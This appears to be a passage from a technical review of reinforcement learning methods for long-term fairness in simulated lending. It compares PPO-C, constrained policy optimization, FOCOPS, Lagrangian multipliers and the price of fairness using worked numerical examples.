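Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, drop the fairness term from the advantage. They instead measure how much people's qualifications are expected to improve under a policy, and penalise a difference between the groups.

Let $g(x,x')$ be the qualification gain when a person moves from state $x$ to state $x'$. The expected total gain for someone in group $j$ who starts at $x$ is

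$$V^{\text{gain}}_j(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t,x_{t+1})\ \middle|\ x_1=x\right].$$

This is a value function like the one for profit, with qualification gains in place of rewards. Let $C$ be the average of $V^{\text{gain}}_1$ over group 1's starting states minus the corresponding average for group 2. A policy satisfies qualification gain parity if $C=0$.

The training objective is

$$J(\theta)=L^{\text{profit}}-\beta_{KL}L^{KL}-\beta_C\,\hat C^{\,2} ,$$

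where $L^{\text{profit}}$ is the usual PPO objective without clipping, $L^{KL}$ penalises large changes to the policy, and $\hat C$ is an estimate of the gap. Lear and Zhang call the last term a constraint, though it works as a soft penalty with a fixed weight. Their algorithm, PPO-C, estimates $\hat C$ from the expected gains that follow each recorded decision. Unlike A-PPO and F-PPO, it can therefore learn that a decision today will affect scores many steps later.

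Gains have to add up along a path, so the total depends only on the first and last states. A rise from 2 to 5 counts the same whether it takes 3 steps or 30. In the experiments, the gain is proportional to the change in the cube of the credit score, because Lear and Zhang assume that progress gets harder at higher levels.

Before rescaling, moving from 6 to 7 raises the cubed score by 127 (343 − 216), and moving from 1 to 5 raises it by 124 (125 − 1). A four-point rise at the bottom of the scale therefore counts for almost as much as a one-point rise at the top. If group 2 starts lower, its scores must rise much more than group 1's for the two groups to make equal gains.

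Equal gains also leave an existing gap in place. In the opening example, the bank that approved 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 produced equal average gains, but the groups remained two points apart. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version that adds the initial gap to $C$. They imagine an earlier period when both groups had the same distribution, and count the difference at the real starting point as a gain that group 1 has already received.

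They estimate this initial gap by simulating what each person's qualifications would have been in the other group. This seems unnecessary for the gain function in their experiments, because their assumptions reduce the gap to the difference between the groups' average cubed scores, which the bank can compute directly.

The second version still does not guarantee equal distributions. If the gain were just the score, a group in which everyone scored 4 would count as equal to a group split evenly between scores of 1 and 7, since both average 4, even though the Wasserstein distance between them would be 3.

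### Direct, indirect and environment-only effects

A group's scores can change because of the bank's decisions or because of outside forces such as the economy. Lear and Zhang separate these influences by comparing the actual policy with two hypothetical ones. The first refuses everybody. Under the second, people move through the same states as under the actual policy, but at each step the calculation includes only the gain they would have made if refused.

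In this example, a person starts with a score of 1, which rises at each step by one point without a loan and by two points with a loan. The gains for two steps, measured as the change in the cubed score, are as follows.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved twice (scores 1, 3, 5) | 26 | 98 | 124 |
| Same scores, gains counted as if refused | 7 | 37 | 44 |
| Refused twice (scores 1, 2, 3) | 7 | 19 | 26 |

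The direct effect is 124 − 44 = 80, the indirect effect is 44 − 26 = 18, and the environment alone accounts for 26. If group 1 consisted of people approved twice and group 2 of otherwise identical people refused twice, the gap would be 98, with 80 from direct effects and 18 from indirect effects. The environment would contribute nothing to the gap because it affects both groups equally.

The indirect effect leaves out some delayed consequences of a loan, even though it is described as a delayed impact. The second loan adds 61 to the gain because the first loan had already raised the score to 3. From a score of 2, it would have added only 37. The extra 24 is a delayed consequence of the first loan, but the calculation counts it in the direct effect.

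In Lear and Zhang's simulation, a refused applicant's score changes only through random drift. The indirect effect therefore captures only how earlier loans, by changing people's scores, alter the effect of that drift. Without drift, the indirect effect would be zero, even if a first loan led to many others.

The environment-only part shows how much inequality would remain if the bank did nothing. *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, by Deng, Jiang and colleagues, also uses causal analysis to find where inequality in reinforcement learning comes from. A bank can try to offset inequality that its own decisions didn't cause, but only by treating the groups differently.

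### Equal chances for equal benefit

The direct effect is closely connected to benefit fairness, which Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim proposed in 2023. The benefit of a loan is how much more qualification a person can expect to gain from approval than from refusal. Benefit fairness requires the bank to give people who would benefit equally the same chance of approval, whatever their group.

If benefits have the same distribution in both groups, a policy that meets this requirement has no gap in direct effects. If the distributions differ, the two goals conflict. Suppose some people would gain 0.8 points from a loan and others would gain 0.2. The first kind makes up 80% of group 1 but 20% of group 2. The bank approves everyone who would gain 0.8 points and half of those who would gain 0.2, whatever their group.

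| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From people with a benefit of 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| From people with a benefit of 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Average direct gain | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The policy satisfies benefit fairness perfectly, yet group 1 gains 0.42 points more per person. Approving everyone in group 2 would raise its average gain to only 0.32. To equalise the gains, the bank would have to refuse people in group 1 while approving people in group 2 who would benefit just as much.

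Lear and Zhang add a penalty for violations of benefit fairness in a variant called PPO-Cb. It compares the approval probabilities of pairs of people, one from each group, and gives each difference the weight

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+|b_1-b_2|} ,$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their benefits. The weight is 1 if the benefits are equal and 1/2 if they differ by $\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ limits the comparison to people with nearly the same benefit, while a very large one penalises almost any difference in approval chances between the groups.

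### Three lending settings

Lear and Zhang tested their algorithms in the simulated bank with random score drift. They trained each method several times with different random seeds and averaged the results, so a single lucky run would distort their comparison less than most others in this field.

In Settings 1 and 2, group 2 starts with lower average scores. Setting 1 takes its repayment probabilities from the Home Credit dataset, and Setting 2 takes them from a dataset from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. In Setting 3, the groups start with the same score distribution, but group 2's scores are more likely to drift down and less likely to drift up. The baselines were plain PPO, A-PPO and F-PPO without action replacement.

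PPO-C earned roughly as much as the competitors. PPO-Cb usually earned less, but made a respectable profit in Setting 2, where A-PPO struggled to make one. Lear and Zhang do not explain A-PPO's weak result. Settings 1 and 2 differ mainly in their repayment probabilities, which probably contributed to it, and a penalty weight that works for one lending market may reduce profit too much in another.

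Both new algorithms had smaller gaps in qualification gain than the competitors in all three settings. Adding the benefit fairness penalty reduced the gap further in Setting 1 but made little difference in the other two.

During training, the direct effect changed more than the indirect one, and the contrast was stronger for PPO-Cb. Lear and Zhang conclude that training is better at reducing a policy's immediate impact than its delayed impact. A simpler explanation is that, by definition, the indirect effect covers only the changed value of score drift, which the bank can influence only through earlier loans. The result is weak evidence about how well PPO-C handles the wider long-term consequences of lending.

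Increasing the weight on benefit fairness in Settings 1 and 2 made PPO-Cb fairer on that measure and reduced the direct effect. In Setting 2, it also brought the groups' loan rates closer together. At least in these simulations, the two goals were compatible over part of their range.

### Each method on its own measure

PPO-C's smaller gap in qualification gain is weak evidence that it is a better fairness method than A-PPO, because PPO-C minimises that gap during training while A-PPO minimises the gap in true positive rates. Lear and Zhang call the result "unsurprising". F-PPO has the same advantage when Hu, Lear and Zhang judge methods by the distance between distributions. A-PPO did best on treatment in two of their three tests, as one would also expect.

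Lear and Zhang make a more informative comparison in Settings 1 and 2, where they measured the Wasserstein distance after training their algorithms to account for the initial gap. Both algorithms achieved smaller distances than F-PPO without action replacement, even though that method uses the distance as its training signal. This supports using a value function for qualifications, since F-PPO accounts for only one step ahead. Lear and Zhang do not report a corresponding test on true positive rates, which would show how much equal treatment is lost under PPO-C.

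*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* trained A-PPO separately for each kind of goal. In lending, A-PPO with true labels sharply reduced the gap in true positive rates, but no algorithm changed the gap in the share of people who would repay much from its starting value of 0.43. Almost half of the disadvantaged group starts in the lowest two of ten score classes, where defaults outnumber repayments, so lending more to people in those classes would have widened the gap.

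The same limit is clearer in the bail simulation, where a decision can worsen a defendant's qualifications but never improve them. The algorithms ended with almost identical gaps of 0.13 or 0.14. In school admission, where the preparatory programme does help students, A-PPO with true labels ended with a slightly smaller gap than plain PPO. A penalty on unequal qualifications can help a disadvantaged group only if the decision-maker can do something to improve that group's qualifications.

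## The trade-off between fairness and return

Making decisions fairer usually lowers the decision-maker's return, and someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Yu and colleagues wanted A-PPO to "algorithmically optimize the trade-off between utility and fairness", but the result still depends on weights they chose by hand.

### What the published weights imply

Yu and colleagues list a different set of weights for each simulation.

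| | β₀ (ordinary advantage) | β₁ (value-thresholding) | β₂ (decrease-in-violation) | β₂/β₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention allocation | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 12.6 |
| Lending | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vaccination | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The ratio in the last column is 30 times larger in attention allocation than in vaccination. Some of that difference comes from min-max normalisation, which Yu and colleagues used everywhere except in attention allocation. In two of the three rows, the weights add up to 1.

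In attention allocation, when the gap is already above the tolerance, a decision that widens it by one percentage point lowers the regularised advantage by 0.63 × 0.01 = 0.0063. An ordinary advantage of 0.126 offsets this, since 0.05 × 0.126 is also 0.0063. A discovered incident is worth 1, so A-PPO in effect gives up about an eighth of an incident to avoid an extra percentage point of disparity. R-PPO, with its weight of 10, deducts 0.1 at every step for as long as the extra point lasts. If it lasts indefinitely and γ is 0.99, the discounted total is equivalent to 10 incidents. Neither trade-off is obviously right, and Yu and colleagues don't justify either one.

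The two kinds of weight also do the same job. Training settles down when the average pushes from profit and from fairness cancel, which for A-PPO means

$$\beta_0\, g_{\text{profit}} + \beta_2\, g_{\text{fair}} = 0 .$$

Each $g$ is an average gradient, and β₁ is missing because its term cancels in the average. R-PPO stops at a point that satisfies the same kind of equation, with its own hand-set weight. The one real difference is in $g_{\text{fair}}$, which in R-PPO is the gradient of the expected total penalty. In A-PPO it covers only one step and ignores how the policy changes later states, so it need not be the gradient of any quantity, and the policy may not maximise anything.

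### The best reply

A defender of A-PPO can argue that the weights are only tuning parameters, like the learning rate, and that the real choice is the tolerance, the largest gap one will accept. A bank could announce a tolerance of 0.05, try many combinations of weights, and keep the most profitable policy that stays within the limit. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues tuned every algorithm this way, and chose the combination with the lowest disparity if none met the limit. A tolerance is much easier to explain to the public than a ratio between two terms of an advantage.

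There is some mathematics behind this reply. Suppose the highest profit a bank can earn with a disparity of $x$ is

$$P(x) = 100 - 200\,(0.3-x)^2$$

for $x$ between 0 and 0.3 (the numbers are invented). Without a fairness term, the bank chooses a disparity of 0.3 and earns 100. Now subtract a penalty of $w\max(0,\ x-0.05)$. With $w = 60$, the best disparity is 0.15. With $w = 100$ it is 0.05, and with $w = 500$ it is still 0.05, because there is nothing left to penalise below the tolerance. The user doesn't have to know the right weight, only one that is large enough.

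This argument supports R-PPO more than A-PPO. It depends on a penalty on the size of the disparity, and in A-PPO that penalty is the value-thresholding term, which has almost no effect on the direction of learning. A very large weight can also do more harm in training than in this calculation, because noise in the penalty can drown out the profit signal. If the user wants a weight that just meets a limit, an algorithm can search for it.

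### A weight that adjusts itself

Constrained reinforcement learning usually does this with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it doesn't. Let $J_C$ be the policy's expected cost, $d$ the limit and $s$ a step size. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, update the multiplier $\nu$ by the rule

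$$\nu \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \nu + s\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

with an optional upper cap. The policy meanwhile trains on $\hat A - \nu \hat A_C$, where $\hat A_C$ is the cost advantage: how much more cost an action leads to than the policy's average action in the same state. So the multiplier method also puts its penalty in the advantage. But $\hat A_C$ looks many steps ahead, and nobody fixes the weight in advance.

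In the invented bank example, the constraint limits the disparity to at most 0.05. If the bank finds the best policy for each value of $\nu$, its disparity is $0.3 - \nu/400$, or zero if that is negative.

| Round | ν with s = 200 | Disparity | ν with s = 600 | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.175 | 150 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 0.113 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 0.081 | 90 | 0.075 |
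| 5 | 93.8 | 0.066 | 105 | 0.038 |

After round 1, for example, the smaller step size gives a multiplier of 0 + 200 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 50. The multiplier then approaches 100, the smallest fixed weight that would have met the limit. With the larger step size, the multiplier overshoots. The bank then spends two rounds with no disparity, earning 82 when it could earn 87.5 within the limit, before breaking the limit again.

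Both columns show that the policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting, which is the approach's main weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against confusing such methods with a hard safety filter. According to Zhang and colleagues, some versions provably converge, but they need learning rates that are hard to tune, and they guarantee nothing during training.

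Real training also tends to oscillate more than this example, because the policy needs time to respond to each new multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common remedies. One adds a quadratic penalty, and the other adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further and estimates outside disturbances so that the controller can compensate for them, though the tests are all in simulation.

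A-PPO resembles a PID controller without the integral term. Its value-thresholding term reacts to the current excess over the limit, and its decrease-in-violation term reacts to the change in that excess. It has no term for the accumulated excess, which would keep raising the weight until the policy met the limit. With a fixed weight of 60, the invented bank would stay at a disparity of 0.15 however long its policy trained.

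### CPO and FOCOPS

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to respect the limit, and not only the last one. Their algorithm, CPO, chooses each new policy $\pi$ by maximising the expected advantage subject to two conditions:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C\bigr] \le d, \qquad D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta .$$

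Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy. The left-hand condition uses data from the current policy to predict the new policy's total cost. The right-hand condition keeps the two policies close, using the average KL divergence, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. CPO thus chooses the small policy change that most increases return while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.

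The prediction is never quite right, because a new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. This is a real guarantee, but it can be a loose one. Suppose the bank wants an average disparity of 0.05 per step. With γ = 0.99, that is a discounted total of 5. If δ and $\epsilon_C$ are both 0.01, the second term is 14, so the bound allows a total of 19, or 0.19 per step.

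The bound also assumes that the current policy is already within the limit and that the algorithm solves each update exactly, which it can't do with a large network. CPO instead uses linear approximations of the objective and the cost, and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. The quadratic approximation involves a matrix with one row and one column for every network parameter, so a network with 10,000 parameters would need 100 million entries. CPO avoids inverting this matrix directly, but the workaround adds more error. Zhang and colleagues point out that CPO therefore needs extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps don't always work.

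Their own algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids the matrix by splitting the update in two. It first works out the ideal new policy without worrying about whether the network can represent it:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

It then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ with ordinary gradient steps. The parameter λ controls how far the ideal policy moves from the old one.

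In the example from the beginning, the bank approves an applicant with a score of 4 with probability 0.6. Approving has an advantage of 0.2 and refusing has an advantage of −0.3. If approving also widens the gap, with a cost advantage of 0.1 against −0.15 for refusing, and λ = 1, then the ideal approval probability is 0.71 with ν = 0 and 0.66 with ν = 1. With ν = 3 it falls to 0.54, below the original 0.6.

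The ideal policy satisfies the same worst-case bound as CPO's update. However, the network only approximates that policy, and in practice Zhang and colleagues keep λ fixed and use a simple update rule for ν, so the guarantee for the trained policy is approximate. They tested FOCOPS on simulated robots. The fairness results for FOCOPS in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* are weak evidence of its ability to meet a limit, because in lending it received a disparity signal that was always zero. A comparison of FOCOPS and A-PPO, both with true labels, would be useful.

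*CSPO* (2026) sorts existing constrained reinforcement learning algorithms into four families: learned multipliers, multipliers with an added quadratic penalty, plain penalties, and methods like CPO that solve a small constrained problem at each update. A-PPO is closest to a plain penalty.

### Learning on real people

CPO and FOCOPS still need a lot of experience, which usually comes from a simulator. Yin and colleagues consider a decision-maker who has no simulator, doesn't know how the population will respond, and has to learn from real decisions. Some unfairness is then unavoidable at the start, so they aim to limit how much builds up.

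The L-UCBFair algorithm works in $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. It estimates the future reward and future fairness of each possible decision rule by regression on all the data so far. It adds a bonus to rules with little data, so that they get tried, and then favours rules with a high total of reward plus ν times fairness. After each episode it raises ν if the estimated fairness falls short of the requirement, and lowers ν otherwise.

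The square-root bounds mentioned earlier apply to regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the fairness limit, and to distortion, the total shortfall in fairness. A fourfold increase in the number of episodes therefore halves the bound on the average per episode. For distortion, the constant in front of $\sqrt K$ is

$$b\,\zeta\,\frac{1+V}{V}\,H^2\sqrt{n^3},$$

where $n$ is the number of features that describe the dynamics, $V$ is an upper limit on the multiplier, $b$ is an unspecified constant and ζ grows very slowly with $K$.

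The bound is probably not useful for a realistic number of episodes. In one of the paper's experiments, an episode has 150 steps and disparity per step can't exceed 1, so no policy can exceed the limit by more than 150 per episode. With ten features and $b\zeta = 1$, the bound falls below 150 only after more than 22 million episodes. Distortion is also calculated from the total across episodes, so an episode well within the limit can offset one that breaks it, which may not help the people who applied during the bad episode.

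Besides linear dynamics, the proof assumes that reward and disparity are linear in the same features, that some policy stays strictly within the fairness limit, and that similar decision rules have similar effects. The decision-maker must also observe the state of the whole population, including who is qualified, so the problem of selective labels applies here too. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the real world often violates such assumptions.

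| Method | What it guarantees | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A-PPO | Nothing about disparity | |
| Learned multiplier | In some versions, eventual convergence to a policy that meets the limit on average | Suitable learning rates |
| CPO | Each update exceeds the limit by at most a bounded amount | Current policy within the limit; exact updates |
| FOCOPS | The same bound for the ideal policy | As for CPO, and the network must match the ideal policy |
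| L-UCBFair | Average regret and net unfairness shrink towards zero | Linear dynamics; a policy well within the limit; full view of the population |

### Training time and tuning time

In the lending test of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, ELBERT took 13.7 minutes to train and SELLF 15.8, compared with 7.3 for PPO, 7.8 for A-PPO and 10.7 for FOCOPS. An extra eight minutes hardly matters to a bank that trains a policy once.

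Tuning A-PPO's two weight ratios by trying five values for each takes 25 runs, or over three hours. FOCOPS takes the limit as an input and finds the multiplier automatically, but the user still has to choose λ. Trying five values of λ would take 53 minutes. A-PPO is the fastest fairness method per run, but it may well take longer than FOCOPS to find a policy that meets a given limit.

### Does fairness have to cost return?

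A limit on disparity only rules out policies, so the best policy that meets the limit can't have a higher return than the best policy overall. If adding a fairness term raises the reward, as it did in the first lending test, training without the term either stopped at a worse policy or maximised something other than the plotted reward.

In practice, a fairness penalty can raise or lower the return. Xu and colleagues trained ELBERT with several values of its fairness weight α. A larger weight raised the final reward in lending and, slightly, in the harder attention task. It lowered the reward in both versions of the vaccination task and made no difference in the original attention task. They conclude that whether there is an intrinsic trade-off depends on the environment. However, the gain in lending can't be intrinsic and more likely came from better training.

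In most cases, a larger weight also made the reward converge more slowly, because the reward signal became relatively weaker. Further increases in the weight also reduced bias by less. The same happens with the invented bank under a squared penalty like ELBERT's, $P(x) - \alpha x^2$. The best disparity is then $120/(400+2\alpha)$, so raising α from 200 to 1,000 lowers it from 0.15 to 0.05, but a further tenfold increase removes only another 0.044. With ELBERT, too large a weight could even make the bias rise again, so it is not safe to assume that any sufficiently large weight will work. Xu and colleagues suspect that instability is the cause, which is plausible because the algorithm has to estimate supply and demand from a limited number of runs, and α multiplies any errors in the estimates.

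Yin and colleagues provide a direct comparison using TD3, a standard deep learning algorithm, with and without a fairness term. Their version with the term, R-TD3, minimises

$$(1-\lambda_\tau)\times\text{loss} + \lambda_\tau\times\text{disparity}, \qquad \lambda_\tau = \tau/H ,$$

at each step τ, so fairness counts for almost nothing at first and for everything at the end. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight follows a fixed schedule and doesn't respond to violations. In a simulated population based on census data, R-TD3 reduced the total disparity but increased the total loss. Fairness had a cost here. Yet L-UCBFair and R-TD3 both did better in the long run than short-sighted policies, including those with a fairness term, because they learned to give up some immediate gain to raise qualification rates in both groups. Planning ahead can make up for the cost of fairness without removing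 it.

### The price of fairness in one round and in many

Jabbari and Wang study the same question without any learning. They define the price of fairness as

$$\text{PoF} = \max\left(1-\frac{\text{return of the best fair policy}}{\text{return of the best policy}}\right),$$

where the maximum is over all possible populations and loan terms. A price of 0 means that fairness is free, and a price of 1 that it can cost everything. A policy is fair if the groups' average scores differ by at most ω after the bank's decisions.

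A fairness constraint can greatly reduce the return from a single round, as in the following example. Two groups of borrowers are equal in size. Members of group 1 repay with probability 5/6 and members of group 2 with probability 2/3. A repaid loan earns the bank 24 and adds 3 points to the borrower's score, while a default costs the bank 60 and subtracts 3 points. The score gap between the groups is already at the limit, so it may not grow.

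| | Expected profit per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +10 | +2 |
| Group 2 | −4 | +1 |

Without the limit, the bank lends to everyone in group 1 and earns 10 per member. With the limit, every loan to group 1 requires two loans to group 2. The best fair policy lends to half of group 1 and all of group 2, and earns 5 − 4 = 1, which is 90% less than the bank earns without the limit.

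Jabbari and Wang prove that in the worst case the fraction of return lost to the fairness limit is at least $1 - O(\omega)$, so it approaches 100% as the limit gets stricter. This holds even if the groups have almost identical score distributions, because a bank may earn nearly all its profit from a few people, and the distributions can differ in those few.

Over many rounds the picture changes. If a bank keeps lending to people whose scores should rise, including those on whom it loses money at first, most of them eventually reach the top of the scale. They then repay reliably and the gap between the groups closes. The initial losses become negligible compared with the later profits. Jabbari and Wang prove two versions of this:

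- If a score changes after every loan, the price falls to $O(p_{\text{fail}})$ as the number of rounds grows, where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the highest chance of default among people whose scores should rise. The gap also shrinks by a guaranteed amount.
- If each person gets several loans before the score changes, the price is zero and the gap becomes as small as one likes. The number of loans needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

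Both results hold with at least 99% probability, but they require strong assumptions. The first version assumes that people whose scores should rise almost never default. If their chance of default is at most 1%, the bank can lose money on them only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns, so an ordinary market would have few investment candidates. The tolerance in this version must also allow for people whom a loan would harm, because their scores don't change. The second version assumes that a loan raises every applicant's expected score, so nobody is too risky to lend to.

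Jabbari and Wang add up profits without discounting, so the early losses become negligible over a long horizon. A bank with a discount factor of 0.99 per step gives the first 50 steps at least 39% of the total weight, however long it stays in business. If the investment takes that long to pay off, fairness lowers the bank's discounted profit over any horizon.

They simulated a million people for 100 rounds, with repayment probabilities that violate a condition of the first theorem. The policy that invested in score growth still reduced the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit. For comparison, the same formula applied to the profits in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives a price of 75% for A-PPO with true labels and 61% for SELLF. Those policies had to equalise true positive rates rather than scores, and they may not have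 been the best fair policies available.

### Choosing from a range of policies

The return lost to fairness varies so much between settings that it is hard to choose a trade-off before seeing what is achievable. FAReL, a framework by Cimpean and colleagues, therefore treats performance and each fairness measure as separate objectives and learns a set of policies with different trade-offs. Stakeholders then compare the results and choose a policy.

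In the invented bank, they might see this list:

| Disparity | Profit |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 95.5 |
| 0.05 | 87.5 |
| 0 | 82 |

Halving the disparity lowers the return by 4.5, and eliminating the rest lowers it by another 13.5. A stakeholder can form a sensible opinion about this trade-off without knowing what β₂ is.

Training A-PPO or R-PPO many times with different weights could produce a similar list, but a weighted sum can miss good options. Suppose only three policies exist, with disparities of 0.30, 0.16 and 0 and profits of 100, 90 and 82. If the penalty is the weight times the disparity, the first policy scores highest for any weight below 60 and the third for any weight above it. The second never scores highest, although it is the most profitable choice for a bank that wants a disparity of at most 0.20.

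Cimpean and colleagues tested FAReL on simulations of job hiring and credit card fraud detection, and reported fairer policies with only a minor loss in performance. They also found that fairness between groups doesn't guarantee fairness between similar individuals, or the reverse, which is another reason to show several measures side by side. Selective labels remain a problem, so a list of trade-offs that depends on unseen outcomes is only as reliable as the simulator or predictions used to estimate them.
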